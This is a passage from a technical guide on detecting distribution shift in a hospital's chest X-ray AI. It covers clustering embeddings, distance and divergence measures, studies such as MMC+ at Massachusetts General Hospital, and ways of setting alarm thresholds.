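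Randomness can also enter before the clustering. Many people first compress their embeddings with UMAP, another method for making low-dimensional maps, as *Unveiling Hidden Clustering* (2026) did with radio bursts from space before running HDBSCAN. Woodland and colleagues repeated their detection of badly outlined liver scans with five random seeds. When they used Mahalanobis distance after PCA, the standard deviation of the AUROC across seeds was at most 0.01 for all four networks. After UMAP, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.08. UMAP had the higher average AUROC on CT scans, so PCA is more repeatable but not always more accurate.

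### Measure the distance to the nearest cluster

The novelty score of a new case is its distance to the nearest centroid:

s(z) = min over k of d(z, μ_k)

The three usual choices for d are

Euclidean: d(z, μ) = ‖z − μ‖

Cosine: d(z, μ) = 1 − (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

Mahalanobis: d(z, μ) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Suppose the new case is at (3, 4) and the centroid is at (6, 8). The Euclidean distance is 5. The cosine distance is 0, because both points lie in the same direction from the origin. If the cluster has a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, with no correlation between the two, the case is one standard deviation away horizontally and four vertically, so the Mahalanobis distance is √17, or about 4.1.

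For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so the two rank cases in the same order. The two distances gave similar results on brain MRI when Schulthess and Konukoglu located tumours by the distance from each patch to the nearest cloud centre. They also tried the likelihood under the most probable cloud. The table gives the AUROC for separating tumour pixels from healthy ones.

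| Score | Raw embeddings | Unit-length embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.929 | 0.955 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.935 | 0.962 |
| Cosine distance | 0.951 | 0.962 |

Normalising the embeddings made the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance almost irrelevant. After PCA, however, our hospital should use Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance, because PCA subtracts the average embedding, which changes the angles between image embeddings.

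Mahalanobis distance requires a covariance matrix, which the hospital should estimate from each image's deviation from its cluster's centroid. Suppose two equally large clusters are centred at −4 and +4 on one axis, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their combined standard deviation is about 4.1. A case at 0, in the gap between them, is four within-cluster standard deviations from either centroid but less than one combined standard deviation, so using the combined covariance would make it look ordinary.

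Giving each cluster its own covariance matrix makes the shortage of data worse, because the hospital must estimate each matrix from that cluster's images alone. Even with 32 components, when a matrix has only 528 distinct entries, distances are less accurate for small clusters. If the clusters are bell-shaped, the average squared distance for new ordinary images will be about 16% higher than for the fitted images in a cluster of 250, compared with less than 1% higher in a cluster of 5,000. Children would therefore look slightly abnormal just because the hospital has few images of them. Large matrices can also require a lot of computing time and storage. For the raw features of one liver MRI network, Woodland and colleagues needed about 2.6 hours to invert a single covariance matrix and 75.5 gigabytes to store the result.

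One remedy is to pool the deviations from all the clusters into a single covariance matrix. This assumes that every cluster has the same shape, which Müller and Hein found to be false for several encoders of everyday photographs. Scaling embeddings to unit length roughly halved the mismatch for one encoder, from 0.26 to 0.12 on their measure. Another is to keep only the variances and ignore the correlations, as Schulthess and Konukoglu did.

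*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) adds 0.00001 to every variance so that the covariance matrix has an inverse. This can matter in directions where the reference images barely vary, because the variances of a 1,024-number embedding of unit length average less than 0.001. Another drawback of separate covariance matrices is that even a distant outlier may seem close to a very loose cluster, because the distance calculation divides every deviation by that cluster's large spread. I would start with a shared matrix for our hospital.

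More dimensions can make detection worse even with these precautions. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) found that Müller and Hein's version of Mahalanobis distance generally did worse on chest X-rays and skin images when the embeddings grew from 384 numbers to 768. The paper's alternative trains a small autoencoder on familiar embeddings, subtracts the autoencoder's reconstruction from each new embedding, and calculates the Mahalanobis distance of what remains. Averaged over tests that included new scanners and children's X-rays, this method reached an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.853 for Müller and Hein's method and 0.816 for the plain length of the remainder. The paper did not test clustering. Our hospital already calculates r, the part of each embedding that PCA discards, and could weight it by its normal variation in the same way.

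### Use one cut-off or several

The monitor flags a case when its novelty score exceeds a cut-off. One global cut-off treats all the clusters alike, while separate cut-offs allow for some being tighter than others. Suppose the embedding has only two dimensions, and the hospital has three clusters:

| Cluster | Centroid | Own cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 1.5 |
| B | (6, 0) | 2.0 |
| C | (0, 8) | 3.0 |

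The global cut-off is 2.6. A case at (2.5, 0) is 2.5 from A, 3.5 from B and about 8.4 from C, so its novelty score is 2.5. That is below the global cut-off but above A's own cut-off of 1.5. A case at (0, 5.2) is 5.2 from A, about 7.9 from B and 2.8 from C, so its score is 2.8. That is above the global cut-off but below C's own. If A contains standing X-rays and C contains bedside ones, the global cut-off misses the first case, an unusual standing image, and flags the second, an ordinary bedside one.

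Dividing each distance by its cluster's cut-off puts the clusters on a common scale:

s(z) = min over k of d(z, μ_k) / t_k

where t_k is the cut-off for cluster k, and the monitor flags a case if s is above 1. The two cases above score 1.67 and 0.93. This version also handles clusters that lie close together. If A and C were only 5 apart, a case could be 2.4 from A and 2.6 from C. It would fail the cut-off of its nearest cluster but fit comfortably within the other one, and the monitor should let it pass. (Choosing the values of t_k to get a tolerable number of false flags is a separate step.)

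Separate cut-offs seem clearly better in this example, but they did no better in the broadest early test. In *Is it all a cluster game?*, Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022) trained image networks in three ways: ordinary training with class labels; SupCon, which uses labels to pull images of the same class together; and SimCLR, which uses no labels. The familiar images were small everyday photographs from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) or CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The unfamiliar images came from the other CIFAR collection or from photographs of house numbers. They formed clusters using class labels, k-means or Gaussian mixtures, varied the number of clusters from one upwards, and measured cosine or Mahalanobis distance.

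The clusters differed in size. In the SupCon network, the radius containing 95% of a cluster's training images was almost 2.5 times as large for the widest cluster as for the narrowest. Even so, a global cut-off gave a slightly higher AUROC than a separate cut-off for each cluster in most cases. The researchers suggest that the clusters overlapped enough for one cut-off to suffice.

The effect of each of the other choices depended on the rest. SimCLR's classes overlapped heavily, and for SimCLR, using a single cluster for all the familiar images with Mahalanobis distance worked best in almost every comparison. With clusters formed from class labels, cosine distance always beat Mahalanobis. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar set, ordinary training with cosine distance beat both of the other training methods. No combination was consistently best, and the results also varied with network size.

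Results on everyday photographs don't establish what works for X-rays. But our hospital's encoder is self-supervised, like SimCLR, so the hospital should run a single cluster with Mahalanobis distance alongside its multi-cluster monitor. If the extra clusters don't improve the flags, they are useful only for measuring occupancy, which is how many cases fall in each cluster.

### What tests on medical data have found

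Few studies have tested clusters as novelty detectors on medical data, and none of those below followed a deployed model through a change of equipment. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 486 studies of medical imaging methods that compare cases with stored reference points such as centroids. Nine dealt with anomaly detection and three with recognising inputs that belong to no known class. The review excluded methods that compare embeddings from a finished encoder with a stored set, as our hospital plans to do, so these counts don't cover all the relevant work.

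In the most direct test of k-means, Boyer, Burns and Whyne (2023), in *Evaluation of at-home physiotherapy*, used smartwatches to record the wrist movements of 42 patients with shoulder injuries and tried to separate their exercises from other activity. They clustered embeddings of exercise recordings and rejected new recordings that lay too far from a cluster centre. The AUROC was 0.820 on exercises recorded in the clinic and 0.744 on recordings from patients' homes. A nearest-neighbour detector that could also use each patient's earlier sessions reached 0.914 and 0.807. At home, the k-means detector kept 88% of the exercise but rejected only about 41% of the other activity. The home figures are rough because they come from 25 recordings of five patients.

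Schulthess and Konukoglu's Dirichlet mixture did much better at a different task, finding lesions within images. Its pixel-level AUROC was 0.962 on brain MRI, 0.955 on liver CT and 0.902 on retinal scans. On brain MRI it was slightly less accurate than comparing each patch with a full store of normal patches, but it took 39 milliseconds per image instead of 422. A modest number of centroids can therefore represent healthy anatomy well, but these results don't establish whether clusters of whole images would detect a new X-ray machine.

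In endoscopy, Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *NCDD*, tested distances to centroids, but each centroid was the average of a labelled class and no algorithm searched for clusters. They trained networks to recognise three normal landmarks in the digestive tract: the Z-line (where the oesophagus meets the stomach), the pylorus (the stomach's outlet) and the caecum (the start of the large bowel). Images of disease or of polyp removal counted as unfamiliar. They expected a normal image to be close to one centroid and far from the other two, and an unfamiliar image to be at similar distances from all three. Their score therefore combines both distances:

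NCDD = α × (sum of distances to the other centroids) − β × (distance to the nearest centroid)

The weights α and β depend on the size of the embedding's values. A low score marks an image as unfamiliar. With ResNet18, the average distance to the nearest centroid was 0.16 for normal images and 0.64 for unfamiliar ones. The sums of the other distances differed relatively little, averaging 5.82 for normal images and 5.36 for unfamiliar ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the nearest distance alone let through 33.5% of the unfamiliar images, and the full score let through 30.9%.

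That is a modest gain for a more complicated score. The full score with ResNet18 had a lower AUROC than seven of nine rival methods on the same images, although it beat all nine with each of three other networks. It also performed poorly on oesophagitis, an inflammation that the network represents much like a normal Z-line.

In *MRI-based patient selection for active surveillance in prostate cancer using U-Found*, Lowry, Breto and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find clusters, but only to explore their embeddings. They trained a SimCLR encoder on prostate MRI, then ran k-means with 12 clusters on 22,290 image slices, each represented by 128 numbers. To interpret the clusters, they looked at the five images nearest each centroid, all from different patients. Most clusters corresponded to a part of the prostate or a type of appearance, and one contained noisy and distorted slices. The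 team had removed blurring from the random alterations used in training, which may have helped the encoder preserve information about image quality.

A cluster of bad images is useful to a person inspecting the reference set, but it is dangerous in an unattended monitor because the next distorted scan would land near that cluster's centroid and get a low novelty score. *Learning in Two-Scales Through LSTM-GPT2 Fusion Network*, a paper on detecting anomalies in sensor data, gives the same reason for clustering only normal data: a run of anomalies may form its own small cluster, whose centre is an outlier.

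Some newer methods set reference points without clustering. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, used an encoder that handles both images and text. For each familiar diagnosis, they averaged the embedding of one example slide with the embedding of the diagnosis's written name, then scored new slides by cosine similarity to the closest average. This method outperformed 40 others across more than 14,700 slides. It suits a hospital that can name every familiar diagnosis, but diagnosis names alone would not distinguish bedside X-rays from standing ones.

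### Cluster the hospital's X-rays

Our hospital runs k-means with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 clusters, using 20 seeds for each. Suppose the results are stable up to eight clusters. For each of the eight clusters, radiographers look at 20 images near the centroid and 20 near the edge, with no more than one image per patient. They recognise several kinds of standing and bedside X-ray, a cluster of children's X-rays, and a cluster of 300 images, most of them overexposed.

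The hospital keeps the centroid of the overexposed cluster and labels it as a known fault. Any new image nearest to this centroid gets a flag, however small the distance. Deleting the cluster would make similar images look novel again, but the hospital could no longer say what was wrong with them. The other seven clusters define what is familiar, and the hospital recalculates their shared covariance without the overexposed images.

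When a new X-ray arrives, the monitor computes its embedding, scales it to unit length and applies the frozen PCA. It measures the Mahalanobis distance to all eight centroids and notes which is nearest. Unless the nearest cluster is the fault cluster, it divides the distance to each of the seven familiar centroids by that cluster's cut-off and takes the smallest result as the novelty score. It then stores the score, the nearest cluster, the single-cluster distance and r with the time and the machine's identifier, so that staff can check whether a run of flags came from one machine.

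## Compare groups of recent cases with the reference

A monitor that scores images one at a time can miss a change in the mix of patients. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, explain the problem using photographs of the retina. Suppose developers validate a model on patients from many clinics, and one clinic then uses it mainly on patients from a single ethnic group. Every new photograph resembles some of the validation photographs, so a detector that looks for outliers finds nothing. But the model may work better for some groups than for others. The sensitivity of the researchers' model for diabetic eye disease ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups.

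To detect this kind of change, a monitor has to compare a whole window (the batch of recent cases) with the reference set. A simple way to do this is to compare their cluster occupancy.

### Count the cases in each cluster

Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, describe an algorithm for doing this. They designed and tested it on written text, but it works on any embeddings:

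1. Run k-means on the reference embeddings and freeze the centroids.
2. Calculate the share of reference cases nearest to each centroid.
3. Assign each recent case to its nearest frozen centroid and calculate the shares again.
4. Measure the difference between the two lists of shares.

For step 4 they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p_k is the reference share of cluster k, q_k is its share in the window, and m_k is the average of the two, then

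JSD = ½ × sum over k of [p_k ln(p_k / m_k) + q_k ln(q_k / m_k)]

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and ln 2 nats (about 0.693) when the two groups have no cluster in common. Comparing each list of shares with the average of the two avoids dividing by zero when a cluster is empty in one group.

Suppose a small hospital has only three clusters, and its occupancy moves from 50/30/20% to 40/30/30%:

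| Cluster | Reference | Window | Average | Contribution in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 50% | 40% | 45% | 0.0028 |
| Seated | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Bedside | 20% | 30% | 25% | 0.0050 |

The total is about 0.0078 nats. The bedside cluster contributes nearly twice as much as the standing one, even though both shares changed by ten points, because going from 20% to 30% is a larger relative change. Some software returns the square root of the divergence, which would be 0.088 here, or uses base-2 logarithms, which would give 0.011. A hospital should check which version its software computes before using a threshold from elsewhere.

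Each cluster's contribution to the divergence can help explain a shift. In one deployment, Gupta and colleagues monitored search queries on an online design platform, comparing a new window of queries every 24 hours with a baseline of 500,000. The divergence rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster, which contained gibberish and queries in languages other than English. Engineers had changed how the platform processed such queries that week.

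The team also varied the number of clusters on three collections of text: newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. More clusters generally produced a larger divergence for the same shift, but the increase leveled off at about 6 to 10 clusters. This range is only a rough guide for X-rays. Splitting a cluster can never lower the divergence, so some of the increase is automatic, and the team did not compare the divergence with what chance would produce.

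### Allow for chance and choose a window

Even if nothing has changed, a window's shares will differ a little from the reference shares. If the cases are independent and the reference set is much larger than the window, the average divergence from chance alone is about

(K − 1) / (8n)

where K is the number of clusters and n is the number of cases in the window. With three clusters, this is 0.00025 for a window of 1,000 cases and 0.005 for a window of 50. A divergence of 0.0078 is therefore strong evidence of a change in the larger window but weak evidence in the smaller one, where about one window in five would reach it by chance.

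The design platform had about 17,000 queries a day, but our chest X-ray hospital has only 200 images a day, divided among eight clusters. Random variation alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.0044 for a single day. The real figure will be higher, because some patients have repeat X-rays and the mix of patients differs at weekends. The hospital should calculate the divergence for each day in its threshold weeks to see what is normal.

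A longer window reduces the noise but dilutes a recent change. If the hospital with three clusters takes 200 images a day and occupancy moves to 40/30/30%, a one-day window should show a divergence of about 0.0078 after one day, against a chance average of 0.00125. A 28-day window would then contain only one day of the new mix, so its divergence would be about 0.00001, well below its chance average of 0.00004. For a smaller move, to 48/30/22%, the longer window is better. The divergence is only 0.00034, which a one-day window can't distinguish from chance, but after four weeks it is about eight times the chance average of the 28-day window.

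Our hospital could run a one-day and a seven-day window side by side. A seven-day window always contains one of each weekday, and the hospital's threshold data comes in complete weeks, so it can measure the normal variation of both windows directly. A 30-day window would contain four Sundays in some months and five in others. (Checking two windows every day also gives chance more opportunities to cause an alarm, which the alarm threshold has to allow for.)

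### Track distance as well as occupancy

The algorithm by Gupta and colleagues assigns each case to the cluster with the nearest centroid, counts the cases in each cluster, and discards the distances. Cases can therefore move far from a centroid without changing the result, as long as no other centroid becomes closer.

Consider the earlier example with centroids at A (0, 0), B (6, 0) and C (0, 8), where A's own cut-off is 1.5. The table shows what happens if a group of cases moves:

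| From | To | Nearest centroid | Distance to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) | (−1.4, 0) | Still A | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| (2.9, 0) | (3.1, 0) | A to B | Stays at 2.9 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | Still A | Stays at 1 |

In the first row, the cases are now almost three times as far from the centroid, but occupancy doesn't change and the monitor flags none of them. Only the distribution of distances reveals the move. In the second row, a tiny movement across a boundary changes the occupancy but not the distances. This can happen when k-means has divided one crowded region into two clusters, and a small change in contrast could then look like a change in the mix of patients. In the third row, neither occupancy nor the distribution of distances detects the move, but the average position of the window's cases in cluster A does.

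Our hospital should therefore track all three. For distances, it could use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 90% of reference images in a cluster have a novelty score below 0.8 but only 65% of the window's images do, the statistic is at least 0.25. The hospital should calculate the statistic separately for each cluster, because overall distances can rise when a loose cluster makes up a larger share of the images, even if no cluster has changed internally.

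### Look for new groups among the flagged cases

An increase in flags may come from many unrelated oddities or from one new kind of image, such as the output of a new machine or patients with a new type of implant. Clustering the flagged images can distinguish these. Our hospital could do it once a week:

1. Collect the images flagged in the past 28 days and keep one per patient, so that one patient with 15 daily X-rays can't form a group alone.
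2. Use their full unit-length embeddings and not the 32 principal components, since the images may resemble each other in a direction that PCA discarded.
3. Run HDBSCAN with a small minimum cluster size, such as ten images.
4. For each group it finds, look at the images and list their dates, machines and wards.

HDBSCAN suits this job because it can leave unrelated unusual images ungrouped. If the monitor flags 2% of ordinary images, the hospital will collect about 112 in four weeks even when nothing is wrong, and some of them may form groups. Running the same steps on the flagged images from four threshold weeks will show which groups are normal. For example, the ordinary flagged images may always include some from a dozen patients with severe curvature of the spine. But if 30 images from 30 patients form a tight group, and all come from one machine since Tuesday, the hospital has found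 something new and can start by checking that machine.

This method can't find a new group that sits inside a familiar cluster, because the monitor never flags its members. To find such a group, the hospital could mix 5,000 recent images with 5,000 reference images from the same season and cluster them together, without labeling which are recent. If nothing has changed, about half the images in each cluster should be recent. A cluster of 300 images of which 270 are recent is very unlikely to arise by chance, unless a few patients supplied most of them.

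### Compare distributions without clusters

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two groups of embeddings pair by pair. It requires a kernel, which is a function that measures the similarity of two cases. The Gaussian kernel is a common choice:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The width σ determines what counts as distant, and according to *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026), people often set it to the median distance between all pairs of cases. The squared discrepancy is then

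MMD² = (average k within the reference) + (average k within the window) − 2 × (average k between the two)

If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.62 within the groups and 0.55 between them, the result is 0.12. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), which credits the measure to Gretton and colleagues (2012), gives an unbiased estimate that leaves out the comparison of each case with itself. To judge whether a value is surprisingly large, a hospital can pool the two groups, split the pooled cases at random many times, and count how often a split gives a value at least as large.

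MMD needs no centroids or boundaries, so it can detect all three moves in the table above, but it doesn't show which kind of image has changed. Tests of this type also lose power as the number of dimensions grows (*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, 2014), which is a reason to apply MMD to our hospital's 32 components rather than the full embedding.

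Koch and colleagues compared MMD with a classifier-based test, in which a neural network learns to distinguish reference images from recent ones. If it succeeds on images it hasn't seen, the two groups must differ. They trained both methods on 1,000 images from each group, at the same low resolution, and set each to give a false alarm 5% of the time. The table shows how often they detected two changes in the retinal photographs:

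| New group contains only | Method | 50 images | 200 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other conditions, such as glaucoma | MMD | 26% | 79% | 100% |
| Patients with other conditions, such as glaucoma | Classifier | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of the lowest acceptable quality | MMD | 12% | 15% | 42% |
| Images of the lowest acceptable quality | Classifier | 23% | 66% | 98% |

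The classifier did better, but it has to learn from recent images before it can test any. Our hospital would need five days to collect 1,000. The changes were also extreme, because every image in the new group came from one subgroup. A partial change would be harder to detect. The MMD test used a kernel that a neural network had learned from the images, so the results don't show how well MMD would work on embeddings from a public encoder.

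The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least average distance that cases must move to turn one group into the other:

W = min over γ of (sum over i and j of γ_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖)

Here γ_ij is the share of cases moved from reference point x_i to window point y_j. The shares leaving each reference point, and those arriving at each window point, must add up to that point's weight. If a new machine moves every embedding by 0.5 in the same direction, W is 0.5. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, W depends on how far apart the clusters are. If 10% of cases move from the centroid of A to the centroid of C, eight units away, W is 0.8. If C were one unit away, W would be 0.1, but the divergence would be the same.

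### MMC+ at Massachusetts General Hospital

The most detailed test of window comparison on a real stream of chest X-rays comes from Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, which they revised in 2026. Their system, MMC+, doesn't use clusters. In the revised version, it calculates a score every day for the previous 30 days by comparing them with a reference period in three respects:

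- **Image appearance:** the Wasserstein distance between embeddings of 1,024 numbers from a medical foundation model called MedImageInsight.
- **Model output:** the Wasserstein distance between the monitored model's predicted probabilities for nine findings.
- **Metadata:** distances for 17 recorded details, such as the patient's age, the machine's manufacturer and the direction of the X-ray beam.

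For metadata that comes in categories, MMC+ uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares:

H = √(½ × sum over k of (√p_k − √q_k)²)

Its predecessor, *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022), used an autoencoder trained on chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. It compared continuous values with Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics and categories with chi-squared statistics. The chi-squared statistic divides by the expected count, so it is undefined when a case comes from a machine that isn't in the reference set. Soin and colleagues tested CheXstray only on artificial shifts, such as side-view images or children's X-rays added to the stream.

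The two systems also correct for window size differently. A small window tends to look farther from the reference than a large one, just because small samples vary more. CheXstray drew 2,500 cases from each window with replacement, however many the window contained, which hid how uncertain a small window was. MMC+ instead draws two random groups, U and V, from the reference period, each the same size as the window W, and calculates

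d = D(U, W) − D(U, V)

where D is the Wasserstein or Hellinger distance. If the window is 0.30 from one reference group and the two reference groups are 0.20 apart, d is 0.10. MMC+ repeats this 20 times and reports the average, with a range that widens when the results vary. It then subtracts the average d of windows within the reference period, divides by their standard deviation, and combines the three parts with equal weight. A score of 0 is therefore typical of the reference period.

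The team chose an alarm threshold of 10 before looking at any shifted data. It comes from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any quantity with a known average and variance can exceed a given value. For a false-alarm probability p in each window, the threshold is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the average, or 9.95 if p is 1%.

Merkow and colleagues applied MMC+ to 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital. They trained the model on studies from July to September 2019, used October to December as the reference period, and monitored January 2020 to June 2021. The score rose sharply in mid-March 2020, soon after the state declared a COVID-19 emergency on 10 March, and never returned to normal. All three parts of the score rose together.

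At a threshold of 10, MMC+ raised no alarm in the 234 windows that ended before 10 March, and it missed 27 of the 479 that ended on or after that date. The published counts imply that the missed windows were the first 27 and that the score therefore crossed the threshold on about 6 April, almost four weeks after the declaration. A 30-day window makes some delay unavoidable. The team also tried windows of 15 and 45 days and found the expected trade-off between delay and noise.

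The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. About 165 of the 234 quiet windows ended before 2020, so they contain data from the training or reference periods. The other 69 overlap so much that they amount to little more than two separate months. The reference period contains only about three separate 30-day windows, all from the last quarter of the year, so the standard deviation used for scaling doesn't reflect variation over a summer or a full winter. All the shifted windows come from one very large event.

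To find out whether high scores coincided with changes in performance, the team used a language model to extract labels from the radiologists' reports. The table shows how often the monitored model's AUROC stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average:

| Finding | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% | 4.9% |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% |
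| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 90.7% | 38.5% |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 88.5% |
| Air around the lungs (pneumothorax) | 100% | 100% |

Performance was less stable when the score was high, but it wasn't always worse. The model became worse at detecting enlarged hearts and better at detecting lung opacity. A low score wasn't a guarantee either, since the AUROC for enlarged hearts was outside its normal range in 29% of the windows below the threshold. (The 100% for pneumothorax means little, because that AUROC already varied widely in the reference period.)

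The model may have performed poorly on enlarged hearts because more X-rays were taken from front to back. The heart is farther from the detector in these images, so it looks larger. In the metadata, their share rose from under 20% to over 40% by mid-2020. MMC+ gave the X-ray's direction a weight of only 0.0008 out of 1, the smallest of the 17 weights. It weighted each detail by how closely its changes followed performance during the reference months, when the share of front-to-back X-rays had not yet risen. A hospital that uses a combined score should therefore also plot each part separately.

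The team also compared MMC+ with two monitors that raise an alarm when a p-value falls below a threshold. Both regularly raised alarms when no substantial shift had occurred. One used MMD, as did *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, the Ontario study in which detection depended heavily on sample size. With thousands of images in each window, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so a distance is more useful than a p-value for judging the size of a change.

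Monitoring each part of the hospital separately gave different results again. In the emergency room, the score rose at the start of the pandemic and stayed high. In an operating room at the outpatient centre, the range of uncertainty widened as the number of X-rays fell. The X-rays then stopped for 50 days, and afterwards the score showed no lasting shift. Our hospital could also monitor its new X-ray machine separately, but at 40 images a day, the machine would need five days to fill a window of 200.

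## Set the alarm threshold

A lower threshold detects changes sooner but gives staff more false alarms to investigate. Our hospital needs a threshold for flagging single images and a separate one for each measure of the whole image stream.

### Flag single images

The most direct way to set a cut-off is to score ordinary images that played no part in fitting the clusters. Our hospital has about 18,000 of these in its threshold weeks. To flag 1% of ordinary images, it finds the novelty score that only 180 of them exceed. (This leaves out the overexposed images, which the monitor always flags as a known fault.)

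The hospital gives each cluster its own cut-off, but the rare clusters have too few images to set one reliably from their most distant 1%. Only about 180 threshold images show children, so 1% of that cluster is about two images. A steadier method starts with each cluster's 90th-percentile distance, which about 18 of the children's images exceed. The hospital then multiplies all these distances by the same factor, chosen so that the monitor flags 1% of all the threshold images. The rate may still differ between clusters, so the hospital should check that it isn't flagging a far higher share of children's images than adults'.

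A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a probability. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare a new case with n calibration cases that nobody used to fit the detector. If high scores mean unusual cases, the formula is

p = (1 + number of calibration cases scoring at least as high as the new case) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The formula works for any distribution of scores, but it assumes that the new image and the calibration images are independent draws from the same distribution. The new image is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so an ordinary image has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less.

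That 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected, and the rate for the set it did collect may be higher or lower. With 999 calibration images, the actual false-flag rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten. With 18,000 independent images, the range narrows to between 0.9% and 1.1%. Our hospital's range will be somewhat wider, because some patients contributed several images.

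Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values of different images slightly dependent, which matters when a hospital combines many of them into a single test, as the standard Fisher's method does. Bates and colleagues calculated that a Fisher test set to a 5% false alarm rate gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time when there are three times as many new cases as calibration cases. By their formula, our hospital's rate would be about 5.1% for one day's images but about 12% for a quarter's.

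Many monitors instead flag anything more than three standard deviations from the average. Distances can't fall below zero and usually have a long tail of high values, so this rule can flag more ordinary cases than a normal distribution would predict. For example, even if a cluster in our hospital's 32 dimensions is perfectly bell-shaped, the squared Mahalanobis distance has an average of 32 and a standard deviation of 8, and about 0.55% of ordinary images will exceed the upper limit of 56. That is four times the 0.135% expected if the distances were normally distributed. Real clusters can have much longer tails, and Cantelli's inequality (the rule behind the MMC+ threshold) allows a rate as high as 10%. A held-out quantile avoids this problem because it is estimated from the actual tail.

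### Estimate how many flags will be right

A 1% false-flag rate does not mean that 99% of flags are right. That depends on how common novel images are. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of them:

| Per day, out of 200 images | 1% truly novel | 0.1% truly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Novel images | 2 | 0.2 |
| Novel images flagged | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary images flagged | about 2 | about 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 45% | about 7% |

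The staff check about as many ordinary images in both cases, but in the second they find a novel image only about once a week.

A hospital that finds this unacceptable can choose q, the average share of wrong flags it will tolerate, and use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the day's m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position j at which the p-value is no greater than j × q / m, and flags that image and every image before it. Bates and colleagues proved that, with conformal p-values, this keeps the share of wrong flags at or below q on average over calibration sets. With 200 images and q at 20%, the procedure flags a single odd image only if its p-value is 0.001 or less. On days with no novel images, the chance of any flag is at most 20%, compared with about 87% for the fixed 1% cut-off. However, the procedure will often miss mildly unusual images.

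The daily number of flags can also serve as a simple alarm. If ordinary images produce an average of two flags a day and the flags are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, and seven or more flags will occur by chance about once in 220 days. If the new X-ray machine takes 40 images a day and the monitor flags 10% of them, the average rises to 5.6 flags a day, and the count will reach seven on about one day in three.

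The flags may not be independent, though. If every flagged patient had two images flagged on the same day, the average could still be two flags a day, but seven or more would occur about once in 53 days. The hospital should therefore count flagged patients rather than images, and compare the daily counts from its 91 threshold days with the Poisson prediction.

### Test a window without counting on independent images

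A permutation test sets a threshold for a whole window by shuffling the data, as the random splits for judging MMD do. Those splits treat every image as independent, so a few patients with daily bedside X-rays could make an ordinary week look significantly different.

Our hospital can reduce this problem by shuffling whole days. It has 13 threshold weeks, so adding the latest week gives it 14 Mondays, 14 Tuesdays and so on. The test then has four steps:

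1. Calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the latest week and the 13 threshold weeks.
2. Make up a week from one randomly chosen Monday, one Tuesday and so on, and calculate its divergence from the days left over.
3. Repeat step 2 for 999 made-up weeks.
4. Add 1 to the number of made-up weeks that diverge at least as much as the real one, then divide by 1,000.

If three made-up weeks diverge as much as the real week, the p-value is 0.004. Shuffling whole weeks would also keep together a patient's X-rays from different days of the same week. But there are only 14 weeks, so the p-value could never fall below 1/14, or about 7%.

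In the retinal study by Koch and colleagues, false-alarm rates stayed close to the chosen level for all three kinds of test. But that study used simulated batches, while a hospital monitoring a live stream will repeat its test every week. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 52 independent weekly tests have a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Lowering the weekly level to 0.1% reduces the yearly chance to about 5%, but the test will then miss more small shifts. It will also need several thousand shuffles, because 999 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.001.

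Overlapping windows make the calculation harder. Subasri and colleagues used a 14-day rolling window for their hospital records, partly because the average patient stayed just under two weeks. If a hospital tests such a window every day, consecutive tests share 13 days of data. A year of daily tests therefore carries the false-alarm risk of more than 26 but fewer than 365 independent tests.

### Use a test that allows repeated looks

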